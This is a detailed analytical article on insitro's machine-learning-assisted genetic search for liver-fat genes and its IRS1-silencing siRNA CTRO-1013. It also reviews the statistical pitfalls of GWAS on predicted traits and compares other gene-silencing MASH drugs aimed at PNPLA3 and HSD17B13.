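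Body fat is one cause of liver fat. In *Effects of metabolic traits, lifestyle factors, and pharmacological interventions on liver fat*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2022) used inherited variants as a natural experiment, comparing people whose genes incline them to different levels of a trait. Genes that raise BMI, triglycerides or insulin also tend to raise liver fat as measured by MRI. A gene that increases body fat therefore also increases liver fat, but indirectly. Such a gene is of little use to a drugmaker looking for a target in the liver, because it might act in the brain, by increasing appetite, or in fat tissue.

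Injured liver cells release enzymes into the blood, so the level of a liver enzyme there is a consequence of injury. Chen and colleagues found that three variants in GPT, the gene for the liver enzyme ALT, were associated with lower ALT and lower predicted liver fat. But a variant that only changes the amount of an enzyme doesn't cause metabolic disease. The model had used low ALT as a sign of a healthy liver, but these people had low ALT because of their GPT variants.

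Using estimates of liver fat can also cause a search to miss real liver-fat genes. People with a damaged APOB gene have trouble exporting fat from the liver, so fat builds up there while their blood lipids are low. A model that associates fatty livers with high blood lipids will tend to underestimate their liver fat. A similar error may explain the odd results for the risk gene PNPLA3 in the insitro preprint. Its signal was weaker in the large routine-measure sample than in the scans, and in the metabolite estimates the risk variant wrongly appeared to lower liver fat.

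*Valid inference for machine learning-assisted genome-wide association studies* (2024), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and elsewhere, shows how common such errors can be. The researchers took 408,325 UK Biobank participants whose type 2 diabetes status they knew, hid the diagnosis for three quarters of them, and had a model fill it in. The correlation with the real diagnoses was 0.6, about the same as for insitro's routine measures. Of the loci found by a GWAS on the filled-in values, 81% did not reach the usual threshold in a GWAS on the real diagnoses. Many of those were probably real but too weak to pass, because only 17% failed at the much looser threshold of 0.05. Others were clearly wrong. The model relied on HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels that also depends on how long red blood cells live, so the GWAS picked up red-cell genes. The University of Wisconsin–Madison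 reported that someone who trusted the predictions would mistake those variants for diabetes variants.

insitro has a reasonable case on the other side. Across the whole genome, variants that raise its routine-measure estimate also tend to raise the risk of diagnosed MASLD, with a genetic correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good evidence that the estimate captures much of the biology of the disease. It says little about any single locus, however. In the diabetes experiment the genetic correlation was 0.99, and the red-cell genes still got through.

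A more useful check is to compare the loci one by one. Of the new routine-measure loci, 196 also appeared in the data from a GWAS of diagnosed MASLD, and 153 of them (78%) had an effect in the same direction. Chance alone would give 50%. If some of the loci are real and always agree, while the rest agree half the time, then about 56% are real. The true share may be higher, because the GWAS of diagnosed disease is noisy and can get the direction wrong for a real locus. For loci that only the routine measures supported, agreement was 64% (25 of 39), not much better than chance. For loci that the DXA estimates also supported, it was 88%, so insitro would do well to start with those.

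Predicted traits have also helped find genes linked to other diseases. *Genetic analyses of eight complex diseases using predicted continuous representations of disease* reports 14 genes that drugs already target and that were found only by using predicted traits, although the benefit varied by disease.

### Correcting for the errors

The simplest remedy is to adjust for body size. Somineni and colleagues included weight and height in the GWAS model, which should remove genes that act only through overall body size, but not genes that determine where the body stores fat or genes for blood lipids. Adjusting for weight can also create false signals. Among people of the same weight, those with a weight-raising variant tend to have fewer of the other causes of high weight, such as a poor diet. If a poor diet also harms the liver, the variant will appear to protect it.

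They also left out measurements, one at a time or in related groups such as liver enzymes or blood lipids, and the estimates hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the model captures liver fat as a whole, but the measurements may instead overlap so much that the remaining ones can replace whatever is missing. In that case, a model without blood lipids might still be tracking general metabolic health.

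A more direct remedy is to check each locus against MRI. All seven of the MRI loci had effects in the same direction in the routine-measure GWAS, and five reached the full threshold there. Checking the new loci against MRI matters more, but it is hard with only 23,658 scans because most of the new variants have effects too small to detect in a group of that size. This should get easier, because the UK Biobank set out to scan 100,000 participants in all.

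Statisticians have also developed methods that combine measurements and estimates without assuming that the estimates are right. Zachary McCaw, who co-wrote the simulation study, helped develop one called synthetic surrogate analysis, or SynSurr. It analyzes the measured trait and the estimate together but as separate traits, so it always reports the genetic effect on the measured trait and uses the estimate only to reduce noise.

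The Wisconsin method, POP-GWAS, reaches a similar result with a formula that is easier to follow. For each variant, it calculates

*b* = *b*(MRI, scanned people) + *w* × [*b*(estimate, unscanned people) − *b*(estimate, scanned people)]

where *w* is a weight that depends on how good the estimates are. A variant such as those in GPT affects the estimate equally in scanned and unscanned people, so the two terms in brackets cancel out on average and no false signal remains. In the diabetes experiment, every locus that POP-GWAS found held up against the real diagnoses, and it found 13 loci where the measured data alone gave 6.

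This protection greatly reduces statistical power. With *n* scanned and *M* unscanned people, the combined data are equivalent to *n* / (1 − *r*² × *M* / (*n* + *M*)) direct measurements. If 23,658 of the 263,000 people have scans and *r* is 0.7, that is about 43,000, compared with 129,000 under the simple rule. Adding more unscanned people would barely help, because the value can't exceed *n* / (1 − *r*²), or about 46,000. About four fifths of the apparent gain over the 23,658 scans therefore depends on the assumption that variants affect the estimate only through liver fat. insitro's preprint uses the estimates alone, so its loci don't have this protection.

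### A separate search for rare variants

Chen and colleagues, at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, studied the same disease but looked for rare variants, with a frequency below 1%, that change the makeup of a protein. Most GWAS variants lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, so it is hard to tell which gene they affect. A variant that damages a protein identifies the gene directly. It also suggests whether a drug should block the gene or boost it. If people with a damaged gene have more liver fat, as with APOB, a drug that blocks the gene would probably increase liver fat too.

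The study covered 736,010 people from the UK Biobank and two American collections, about three quarters of them of European ancestry. Using MRI measurements where they existed and diagnoses everywhere else, the researchers found only four genes. Then, much as insitro had done, they trained a model to predict liver fat, using 183 kinds of data from 38,876 people with MRI scans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with measured liver fat. Using these predictions for nearly 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank, which insitro had also used, they found another 23 genes, for a total of 27. Only the first four genes therefore came from the analysis of all 736,010 people.

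Their results show the same strengths and weaknesses as insitro's. Of 40 variants known from earlier studies, the analysis of predicted liver fat recovered 18 at the full threshold, compared with 13 for MRI. But it also picked up FTO, a gene known mainly for its effect on body weight, and missed several liver-fat genes that the real measurements had detected, including GPAM and MTTP. The strongest rare-variant signal was in SHBG, a gene for a blood protein. The level of that protein was one of the model's most important inputs, so the signal could have appeared even if the gene has no effect on the liver.

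Chen and colleagues expected false hits of this kind, so they followed up a gene only if it also had some association with measured liver fat or diagnosed disease, or with both liver enzymes and signs of metabolic dysfunction. This filter was lenient, using the ordinary 1-in-20 significance level, but it addresses the right problem. They also searched for outside evidence and found some for 23 of the 27 genes.

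One of the 27 is INSR, the gene for the insulin receptor, where a rare variant was associated with lower predicted liver fat. IRS1 codes for a protein that passes on that receptor's signal inside the cell. This is encouraging for insitro's choice of IRS1, because a different team reached the same pathway through a different kind of variant. But both teams relied on similar blood tests from many of the same people, and insulin affects body fat and blood lipids as well as the liver. Stronger support would therefore have to come from measured liver fat or experiments.

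## From the gene IRS1 to the drug candidate CTRO-1013

insitro has run experiments on IRS1, first in liver cells and then in mice and monkeys. They led to CTRO-1013, an siRNA drug that lowers production of the IRS1 protein in the liver.

### How insulin makes the liver produce fat

After a meal, the pancreas releases insulin, which causes the liver to make less new glucose and turn surplus carbohydrate into fat. *Lessons from Mouse Models of High-Fat Diet-Induced NAFLD* (Nakamura and Terauchi, 2013) describes the chain of signals. Insulin binds to its receptor on the cell's surface, and the receptor attaches phosphate groups to IRS1 and a closely related protein, IRS2. These proteins activate the enzyme PI3K, which modifies a molecule in the cell membrane. The modified molecule helps switch on another enzyme, Akt, which produces many of insulin's effects on sugar and fat. In the liver, almost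 all of the receptor's signal passes through IRS1 or IRS2.

In obesity and type 2 diabetes, the liver keeps making glucose despite high insulin, as if it no longer responded to insulin, but it also keeps making fat. Researchers call this selective insulin resistance.

Kubota, Kubota and colleagues (2016), in *Differential hepatic distribution of insulin receptor substrates causes selective insulin resistance*, traced selective insulin resistance to where IRS1 and IRS2 are found in the liver. The liver cells that make most of the glucose lie near the incoming blood vessels, and those that make most of the fat lie near the outgoing vein. In mice, IRS1 was twice as abundant in the fat-making zone, while IRS2 was evenly spread. A high-fat diet sharply reduced IRS2 in both zones but left IRS1 unchanged. The glucose-making cells therefore lost much of their insulin signal, while the signal grew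 stronger in the fat-making cells, which still had plenty of IRS1.

Findings in human tissue fit this account. Biopsies from 30 patients with fatty liver disease contained more IRS1 and less IRS2 than samples from 30 healthy liver donors. IRS1 activity in biopsies of fatty livers was also correlated with the activity of FAS, an enzyme that makes fatty acids, according to the review *Potential role of microRNAs in selective hepatic insulin resistance*. But the higher IRS1 might be a result of fatty liver rather than a cause.

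Deleting the gene is a better test. Kubota and colleagues bred mice that lacked IRS1 only in the liver and fed them a high-fat diet for eight weeks. Ordinary mice and mice without liver IRS2 developed fatty livers. The mice without liver IRS1 were protected, and their livers made less new fat. However, their blood glucose rose higher after a dose of sugar than in ordinary mice. A drug that silences IRS1 in the liver might have both effects.

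The mechanism that lowers the fat is less clear. The usual fat-synthesis genes were about as active in these mice as in ordinary ones, but several genes for taking up and storing fat were less active. *Role of Insulin Resistance in MAFLD*, another review, reports that after feeding, mice without liver IRS1 had less SREBP1c, which switches on fat-synthesis genes. IRS1 may therefore affect both how much fat the liver makes and how much it stores, depending on diet.

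### Switching IRS1 off and on in liver cells

insitro used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to test IRS1 in both directions. In a knockout, an enzyme cuts the gene at a site that matches a short guide RNA, and the cell's faulty repair disables the gene. In CRISPR activation, a version of the enzyme that can't cut DNA carries proteins that make the gene more active. insitro did this in HepG2, a line of liver cancer cells that grows easily in the laboratory, and in liver cells taken from people. It exposed the cells to increasing doses of fatty acids, glucose and insulin, and then examined them under a fluorescence microscope.

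Cells with IRS1 suppressed contained a few small fat droplets, while cells with IRS1 activated were packed with large ones. Both results together strengthen the case, because suppressing the gene might reduce fat by making the cells unhealthy, but that wouldn't explain why activating it increases fat.

Testing genes one at a time in separate dishes would be slow for a company with hundreds of loci to follow up. A pooled imaging screen tests many in the same dish:

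1. Scientists make a library of guide RNAs, usually several for each gene, and package them in viruses.
2. They add so little virus that most infected cells receive only one guide. With an average of 0.3 viruses per cell, about 26% of cells are infected, and 86% of those have exactly one.
3. The cells grow together. The scientists stain them for fat or other features and photograph them.
4. The scientists then read a short genetic sequence inside each cell, still in the dish, by adding fluorescent chemicals and taking a new picture for each letter. The sequence identifies the guide, and so the gene that CRISPR altered.
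5. Software compares the cells that share a target gene with cells that received a harmless guide.

For a screen of 500 genes with four guides each and 300 cells per guide, the scientists would need pictures of 600,000 usable cells. Because all the cells share a dish, the scientists can't mistake differences in temperature or nutrients between dishes for the effect of a gene. In 2023, Sivanandan, Leitmann and colleagues at insitro described a version that stains several parts of the cell at once. A neural network then groups genes whose loss changes the cells' appearance in similar ways.

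insitro's article on IRS1 doesn't specify whether the gene went through a pooled screen or whether insitro tested it alone. In a separate program, insitro screened genes in human fat cells, combining images with measurements of gene activity and of how the cells release fat, according to BioPharma Boardroom's *insitro Uncovers Novel Peripheral Obesity Target Through AI-Enabled Brown Fat Genetics*.

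Such screens can't detect every effect of losing a gene. If the loss changes what a cell releases into its surroundings, the neighboring cells in the pool will mask the effect. A dish of liver cells also has no fat tissue, muscle or pancreas, so it can't show how those organs would respond. Fat droplets in liver cells aren't evidence about fibrosis either, because a different cell type, the stellate cell, lays down scar tissue.

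### Predicting the result without the experiment

A model that could predict what happens when a gene is altered would save much of this work. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with very simple alternatives. They published the results as *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. One test used leukemia cells in which earlier researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict how activating each of the other pairs would change the activity of genes throughout the cell. The simple alternative was to add the two separate effects:

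change from A and B together = change from A alone + change from B alone

This formula assumes that the genes never interact, yet every deep-learning model made larger errors than it did. In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of altering genes absent from their training data. None consistently did better than guessing that every gene has the average effect of the genes in that data.

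Miller and colleagues disputed the wider conclusion later that year, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They argued that common metrics barely distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones, and that the models do beat the average on better metrics. The objection is reasonable because most genes hardly change in any given experiment, so even an uninformative prediction will be nearly right about them. But a model that beats the average may still not be accurate enough for choosing a drug target.

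Neither paper tested insitro's models, and both concern gene activity rather than images of fat droplets. Insitro did the experiments, so the case for IRS1 doesn't depend on predictions of their results. Such predictions would matter more if insitro used them to decide which genes to leave untested.

### Why silence a gene whose loss goes with more liver fat?

insitro reports that people with more damaging IRS1 variants have more liver fat and higher levels of liver enzymes in the blood. By the usual reasoning from genes to drugs, a company would then try to make IRS1 more active. CTRO-1013 does the opposite. The same problem arises with scarring: *Non-alcoholic fatty liver disease*, a review of the genetics, links a variant that weakens IRS1 to high blood sugar and more liver fibrosis.

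insitro's accounts don't explain the mismatch, but the likely reason is that an inherited variant affects IRS1 throughout the body, while the drug acts mainly in the liver. With less IRS1, fat tissue responds poorly to insulin and releases more fatty acids, and the pancreas produces extra insulin to compensate. Both reach the liver. If the liver still has enough IRS1 to respond, the extra insulin makes it produce more fat. A drug that lowers IRS1 only in the liver would interrupt the last step without causing the earlier ones.

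Some human evidence supports this. A common variant near IRS1 lowers the gene's activity in fat under the skin and around the organs, according to *Association of single nucleotide polymorphisms with insulin secretion, insulin sensitivity, and diabetes*. The same study found a borderline association between the variant and insulin resistance in 313 women who had had diabetes during pregnancy. In *IRS1 DNA promoter methylation and expression in human adipose tissue*, a study of 142 people, carriers of a variant near IRS1 tended to have higher triglycerides, glucose and insulin despite weighing less. Those differences weren't statistically significant, but they agreed with earlier reports.

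*Pathogenesis of the Metabolic Syndrome* describes a person with an inherited mutation in AKT2, the gene for one form of Akt, the enzyme that comes after IRS1 in the chain. The person had diabetes, too little fat tissue in parts of the body and a fatty liver. But obese mice that lack Akt2 only in the liver don't accumulate liver fat, as Kubota and colleagues note. Losing AKT2 throughout the body and losing it only in the liver therefore also seem to have opposite effects on liver fat, although the comparison is between one person and a strain of mice.

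People with mutations that disable the insulin receptor have high glucose and very high insulin, yet they don't develop fatty livers. Extra insulin doesn't make the liver fat when the liver can't respond to it at all, which also supports blocking the insulin pathway there.

Other mouse experiments, by Nakamura and Terauchi, complicate the explanation because they suggest that losing IRS1 throughout the body is not enough to cause fatty liver. On a long-term high-fat diet, mice that lacked IRS1 in every tissue became severely insulin resistant, but their livers looked almost normal and contained less fat than those of ordinary mice. Only 9.1% had liver nodules, compared with 63.6% of ordinary mice on the same diet.

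The difference may depend on how much IRS1 remains. These mice had none, whereas a person with one damaged copy of the gene usually also has a working copy, which may let the liver respond to the extra insulin. But in *Partial impairment of insulin receptor expression mimics fasting*, partly reducing the insulin receptor in tissues outside the brain prevented and reversed fatty liver in adult mice. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the experiment reduced the receptor rather than IRS1, and did so in adulthood rather than for life.

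insitro's use of estimated liver fat could also contribute to the mismatch, because a variant that raises triglycerides through its effects on fat tissue would raise the estimate even if it left the liver alone. Body size may matter too. Zhao, Lockhart and colleagues (2025), in *Population-scale gene-based analysis of whole-genome sequencing provides insights into metabolic health*, found that people with variants that cut the IRS1 protein short are shorter and have less lean tissue. Compared with other people of the same height and weight, they would therefore tend to have more body fat. If insitro adjusted its analysis of damaging variants for height and weight, as it did in its GWAS, this could make IRS1 loss look worse for the liver than it is.

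The experiments give good reason to think that lowering IRS1 in the liver reduces liver fat. The whole-body explanation is plausible but unproven. A variant that lowers IRS1 only in the liver and is associated with less fat on MRI scans would be much stronger evidence, but none of these studies identifies one.

The mismatch also limits how much support human genetics gives the drug. insitro (2026) points out that targets with genetic support have historically been two to four times more likely to lead to an approved drug. Genetics helped identify IRS1, but the evidence for silencing it comes mainly from experiments in cells and mice.

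### What the drug did in mice and monkeys

insitro (2026) presented its fullest set of animal results on 8 June at a meeting of the American Diabetes Association. The mouse results compare treated animals with others that received only the vehicle, the liquid that carries the drug.

| Animals | Treatment | Measured after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice made obese by diet | One dose, amount not stated | One month | IRS1 in the liver down 85%, new fat production down 59%, liver triglycerides down 45% |
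| Mice with diet-induced liver scarring | 1 mg per kg of body weight every four weeks | 16 weeks | TIMP-1 in the blood down 37%, CK-18 down 68% |
| Cynomolgus monkeys | Dose not stated | 90 days | Sustained reduction in IRS1, no effect on glucose control |

The first experiment shows that the siRNA reaches the liver and works there as insitro designed it to. Triglycerides fell less than new fat production, probably because the liver also takes in fatty acids from fat tissue, and a liver-targeted drug doesn't directly stop that. Earlier, insitro had reported that CTRO-1013 lowered liver triglycerides by 60% and also lowered liver enzymes, but it didn't state the dose or the length of treatment. The 45% and 60% figures may come from different experiments.

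The obese mice also had better activity scores, but insitro hasn't reported the three parts of the score separately, so the improvement could come from the fall in fat alone.

The second experiment is closer to the disease that MASH drugs have to treat, but the results in the table come from blood tests. TIMP-1 is a protein that blocks the enzymes that break down scar tissue, so a high level suggests that scar is building up. CK-18 is part of the internal skeleton of liver cells, and fragments of it enter the blood when the cells die. The lower levels suggest that fewer liver cells were dying and that scar was less likely to build up, but they don't show that the liver contained less scar. To find that out, insitro would have to examine liver tissue, for example by measuring collagen, the main protein in scars, or by having a pathologist grade the fibrosis.

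insitro said in June that further tissue analyses were under way. It also refers to earlier data in which fibrosis-related genes became less active. That evidence does come from tissue, but it shows how active the scarring process is, and scar that has already formed can remain long after the process slows.

The announcement doesn't give the number of animals or how much the results varied. A 68% fall in a group of six mice would be much less certain than the same fall in a group of thirty.

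### Does IRS1 affect scarring directly?

insitro believes that silencing IRS1 reduces scarring partly by a route other than removing fat. A drug that did so would be more valuable than one that only removes fat. insitro's evidence from human genetics is that IRS1 remains associated with fibrosis after it adjusts for liver fat.

That adjustment works fully only if the measure of liver fat is accurate. Suppose IRS1 affects scarring only through fat, and that researchers adjust for an estimate of fat instead of a true measurement. If the estimate has an R² of *R*² against true liver fat, then roughly

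share of the effect that remains after adjustment = 1 − *R*²

insitro's estimate from routine blood tests and body measurements had an *R*² of 0.37, so about 63% of the effect would remain, and IRS1 would appear to act on scarring by a separate route. With the X-ray estimates, which had an *R*² of 0.64, 36% would still remain. insitro's combined estimate may be more accurate than either, but the company hasn't published its *R*². The fibrosis measure was also derived by machine learning, which adds another source of error.

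The mouse results don't show whether IRS1 affects scarring independently of liver fat, because liver fat fell along with the blood markers. insitro could compare treated mice with mice that lost the same amount of liver fat through diet. If scarring fell further in the treated mice, IRS1 would probably have an effect of its own.

### The risk to blood sugar

The most obvious danger for patients is that silencing IRS1 will raise blood glucose, as deleting the gene from the liver did in mice. Nakamura and Terauchi cite estimates that 66% to 83% of people with fatty liver disease are already insulin resistant. In their own experiments, higher glucose alone didn't worsen liver disease in mice, but it would still be a serious side effect in people with diabetes.

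insitro's monkey result is encouraging, but much depends on which monkeys it used. A healthy liver has IRS2 to take over some of the work of IRS1. In fatty livers, IRS2 is already low, so silencing IRS1 might leave little insulin signal in either zone. insitro doesn't report whether the monkeys were obese or insulin resistant, and its announcement doesn't include glucose results for the mice. The drug also leaves some IRS1 in place, about 15% in the first mouse experiment, which may be enough to avoid the problem seen when the gene is missing altogether.

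Zhao and colleagues found that people born with truncated IRS1 have only a modestly higher risk of type 2 diabetes. This is somewhat reassuring about CTRO-1013, but most carriers of IRS1 variants don't have MASH, and they have had their whole lives to adapt. Truncating variants in IRS2 raise the odds of diabetes more than sixfold, so it is important that CTRO-1013 avoid affecting IRS2. insitro designed it to be selective for IRS1.

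Mouse livers also differ from human ones. Mice on long-term high-fat diets develop inflammation, scarring and tumors but rarely full cirrhosis. Mice can also respond to drugs differently than people do. Thiazolidinediones, diabetes drugs that make the body more sensitive to insulin, reduce liver fat in people, but Nakamura and Terauchi reported that this had not been shown in mouse models.

### A first human trial in 2027

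In June, insitro was still preparing CTRO-1013 for human testing, which it expected to begin before the end of 2026. Insitro has an option to use Eli Lilly's GalNAc technology to deliver two of its siRNA molecules to the liver, according to Business Wire.

The trial is behind schedule. On 8 September, insitro said that its programs aimed at regulators of liver fat and fibrosis would enter human trials in early 2027. It didn't name CTRO-1013, but the description fits. The company gave no reason for the later date and has not announced a first dose since. A delay of a few months is common at this stage and doesn't by itself indicate a problem with the drug.

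In the same announcement, insitro named Hideo Makimura chief medical officer to lead its move into human testing. Makimura previously ran early trials at Johnson & Johnson, including a Phase 1 trial of an siRNA drug aimed at PNPLA3, and then worked on a gene therapy for an inherited form of dilated cardiomyopathy.

Even a small early trial of CTRO-1013 could test the main idea behind the drug, if it includes people with fatty livers and not only healthy volunteers. MRI scans could show whether silencing IRS1 lowers liver fat, and blood tests could show whether it raises glucose. Testing whether the drug reduces scarring would take a longer trial, probably with biopsies.

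## Drugs that silence liver-disease genes: PNPLA3 and CIDEB

CTRO-1013 has not yet entered its first human trial, but other companies have given patients drugs that silence different liver genes, chosen using human genetics. AstraZeneca was one of them, and it dropped its most advanced attempt less than a year before signing the insitro deal.

### How often genetically supported drugs succeed

About one in ten drug programs that enter human trials ends in approval. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, examined whether programs with genetic support succeed more often. They took single-drug programs added to a commercial database since 2000 and counted each target-disease pair once, which gave 29,476 pairs. Using 81,939 links between genes and traits, they counted a pair as genetically supported if the target's gene was linked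 to the disease or to a very similar trait. This was true of 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%.

They then calculated

relative success = success rate with genetic support ÷ success rate without it

where success means getting from Phase 1 to the market. The answer was 2.6. If 10% of all programs succeed and about 7% have genetic support, the success rates are roughly 23% with support and 9% without. The first figure is close to the 24.5% implied by the more generous assumptions about insitro's milestones. Even so, about three in four genetically supported programs fail.

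Most of the advantage appeared in Phases 2 and 3, which test whether a drug works. It was more than threefold for metabolic diseases. It was also larger, at 3.7-fold, for genes from a catalog of inherited diseases. A single gene often causes these diseases, so there is less doubt about which gene is responsible. The size of a variant's effect made no clear difference, probably in part because a drug can act on a gene much more strongly than a variant does.

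King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, had already found that genetic evidence more than doubles the approval rate when the responsible gene is clear. For single-gene diseases, they found that the evidence also predicted later approvals. This matters because most of the genetic links in Minikel and colleagues' data came to light after the drug programs had begun, so companies had mostly chosen those targets for other reasons. The 2.6 figure is therefore evidence that successful targets often turn out to have genetic support, not that a company will do well by working through a list of GWAS results.

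Type 2 diabetes gives an idea of how many genes on such a list are targets of marketed drugs. Before 2020, GWAS had linked 217 genes to the disease. Excluding genes also supported by inherited forms of the disease, only one of them is the target of a marketed diabetes drug. Newer studies added 645 genes, two of which are targets of marketed drugs. By comparison, marketed drugs target four of the 19 genes known from inherited forms. At the GWAS rates, insitro's 480 liver-fat signals would contain one or two targets of successful drugs. That estimate may be too low, because nobody has tried to make drugs for most of the diabetes genes, and programs that did start from genetics took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial.

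### AZD2693 and the PNPLA3 risk variant

PNPLA3 looked like an excellent target by these standards. The risk variant, called 148M, replaces the amino acid isoleucine with methionine at position 148 of the protein. It promotes liver fat, inflammation, scarring and cirrhosis, and raises the risk of dying from liver disease. In *AZD2693, a PNPLA3 antisense oligonucleotide, for the treatment of MASH* (2025), Armisen, Rauschecker and colleagues describe it as the genetic risk factor with the largest effect on whether MASH leads to poor liver outcomes. *Beyond Fat*, a 2026 review, reports that a risk score combining PNPLA3 with a few other genes is associated with about three times the odds of liver cancer.

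The normal PNPLA3 protein helps break down triglycerides in the liver. According to another review, *Current Drug Development Pipeline for MASLD and MASH*, the 148M version does this poorly and also interferes with a second enzyme that breaks down triglycerides. The reason for silencing the gene is to stop this interference, which should let the second enzyme work again. If weak activity were the only problem, removing the protein would make matters worse.

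AZD2693 is an antisense drug with a GalNAc tag that carries it into liver cells. AstraZeneca's scientists and their collaborators first tested it in cells from people with two copies of the 148M variant and in mice with the human gene. In the first of two Phase 1 trials, overweight but otherwise healthy volunteers received a single dose of 2 to 110 mg. In the second, people with two copies of the variant and at least 7% liver fat received three monthly doses of 25, 50 or 80 mg.

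At 80 mg, the drug lowered PNPLA3 messenger RNA in the liver by 89%, and it also lowered the protein. By week 12, liver fat had fallen by 7.6% on the 25 mg dose and 12.2% on the 50 mg dose, after subtracting the change on placebo. The triglycerides in participants' blood contained more polyunsaturated fatty acids, which the liver tends to retain when PNPLA3 works badly. Two blood markers of inflammation fell, and nobody stopped treatment because of side effects.

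The liver-fat figures are ambiguous because liver fat is itself measured as a percentage, and the paper's abstract doesn't specify whether the falls are relative or in percentage points. For someone who starts at 20% liver fat, a fall of 12.2 percentage points would leave 7.8%, a large improvement, while a relative fall of 12.2% would leave 17.6%, a small one. If the falls were relative, the drug had only a weak effect on liver fat, which was an early warning.

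### The FORTUNA trial

AstraZeneca began a Phase 2b trial called FORTUNA in March 2023. According to its US registry entry, *A Study to Evaluate AZD2693 in Participants* (2023), patients had to carry the 148M variant and have stage F2 or F3 fibrosis and an activity score of at least 4, with at least one point each for fat, inflammation and ballooning. They would receive monthly injections of AZD2693, at one of two doses, or a placebo for a year, and then have a biopsy. The main endpoint was MASH resolution without worse fibrosis, and fibrosis improvement was a secondary endpoint.

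In its third-quarter results in November 2025, AstraZeneca listed the trial as "discontinued due to efficacy", according to Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca drops MASH drug over disappointing phase 2 data*. The trial itself probably ran to its planned end. AstraZeneca's web page for FORTUNA, *A study to evaluate AZD2693 in participants*, lists it as complete, with 220 patients instead of the planned 180. The study ended on 29 September 2025, eleven weeks after the last patient reached the main measurement on 14 July, which fits the planned follow-up from week 52 to week 64. AstraZeneca therefore seems to have dropped the drug after seeing a full year of results.

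On 21 November 2025, AstraZeneca notified the European Medicines Agency that it was ending development of AZD2693 for adults and children. The *Notification of discontinuation of a paediatric development* gives the company's reasons as "lack of efficacy and an unfavourable benefit-risk profile". The notice doesn't describe any harm, and even mild side effects outweigh the benefit of a drug that doesn't work, so this wording doesn't show whether AZD2693 was dangerous.

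AstraZeneca doesn't appear to have published the FORTUNA results. A February 2026 review, *Genetic Predisposition to MASLD*, found none, and AstraZeneca's page for the trial, last verified in September 2026, shows none. Outside researchers therefore can't tell how many patients' MASH resolved, whether liver fat fell or whether patients with two copies of the variant did better than those with one.

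### Why AZD2693 may have failed

A weak drug seems an unlikely explanation, because AZD2693 removed most of its target in Phase 1. But the registry entry doesn't give the two FORTUNA doses, and they may have been lower than the 80 mg dose that produced the 89% fall. PNPLA3 is also active in stellate cells, which make scar tissue. AZD2693 may have left the faulty protein there untouched, because its GalNAc tag delivers the drug to the main liver cells. That could explain a lack of effect on scarring, but not on the main endpoint, which required inflammation and ballooning to improve.

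*Beyond Fat* suggests that treatment may have come too late or been too short, because advanced fibrosis is hard to reverse. The same objection applies, because patients could meet the main endpoint without any improvement in fibrosis. A better argument is that other causes take over as the disease progresses. Inflammation and poor metabolic health may keep injuring the liver once a patient has MASH with significant scarring, even after a drug removes the protein that helped start the disease.

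The trial may also have included too many patients whom the drug couldn't help. The Phase 1 patients all had two copies of 148M, but FORTUNA was open to any carrier, including people with one copy. A rival PNPLA3 siRNA tested by Johnson & Johnson cut liver fat by up to 40% at 12 weeks in people with two copies and had no effect in people with one, according to *Genetic Predisposition to MASLD*. If AZD2693 behaved the same way, any patients with one copy would have reduced the average effect.

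AstraZeneca hasn't reported how many patients in FORTUNA had two copies of the PNPLA3 risk variant, so the trial's chance of detecting a benefit can only be estimated from assumed response rates. If each of the three groups had about 73 patients, all with two copies, and MASH resolved in 15% of patients on placebo and 35% of those treated, each dose would have had about an 82% chance of a statistically significant result. If half the patients had only one copy and the drug did nothing for them, the treated group's rate would fall to 25%, and the chance of a significant result to about 33%.

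The variant also may not be the main cause of a carrier's disease. *Beyond Fat* distinguishes patients whose disease arises mostly in the liver, often because of PNPLA3, from those whose disease is part of wider metabolic problems. In the studies it draws on, the two groups' biopsies looked alike at the start, but the second group's risk of type 2 diabetes was more than twice the first's. Many people fall between the two groups, and PNPLA3 contributes to both patterns. Silencing PNPLA3 might help the first group more, but nobody has tested this in a trial designed for the purpose.

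The remaining possibility is that PNPLA3 is the wrong target for treating MASH, even though it helps cause the disease. The genetic evidence shows that living with the 148M protein from birth damages the liver, but not that removing the protein in middle age repairs the damage, or that a liver without any PNPLA3 is healthy. Silencing the gene may also harm the heart. *Current Drug Development Pipeline for MASLD and MASH* cites a genetic study that linked impaired PNPLA3 to a higher risk of coronary heart disease and heart attack.

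Dilution is the easiest of these explanations to check, because AstraZeneca could publish the results separately for patients with one and two copies of the variant. Alnylam is running a Phase 2a trial of its own PNPLA3 siRNA, pivicasiran, only in people with two copies. Some of them also take an obesity drug. As of May 2026, Eli Lilly had an siRNA in Phase 1 trials, Pfizer had a pill in Phase 1 trials, and the US company Madrigal had licensed the siRNA that Johnson & Johnson tested.

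### AZD7503 and the HSD17B13 gene

AstraZeneca had already dropped another gene-silencing drug for MASH. AZD7503, an antisense drug from the US company Ionis, lowered production of the liver protein HSD17B13. By 2023 AstraZeneca had begun a study in people with suspected MASH. It ended the program in early 2024 as part of a "strategic portfolio prioritization", Fierce Biotech reported. This explanation does not make clear whether the drug had disappointed or AstraZeneca preferred others, including AZD2693.

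The genetic argument for HSD17B13 is simpler than the one for PNPLA3. In 2018, researchers who compared DNA and health records from nearly 50,000 people found an HSD17B13 variant that seemed to protect against chronic liver disease, according to BioPharma Dive. The variant disables the gene, so a drug that silences the gene would mimic what the variant already does in healthy people.

Other companies have continued development. Regeneron and Alnylam's siRNA, rapirosiran, is in Phase 2. GSK's siRNA lowered HSD17B13 messenger RNA by an average of 79% in an early trial, according to *Predicting response to GLP-1–based therapy in MASLD/MASH*, a review from October 2026. *Beyond Fat* reports 93%, perhaps for a higher dose, and a 42% fall in the liver enzyme ALT. GSK then tested the drug in 284 patients with F3 or F4 fibrosis, with biopsies at one year. In the F3 group, fibrosis improvement and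 MASH resolution are both main endpoints. The trial finished in October 2026, and its results, still to come, will be an important test of the target.

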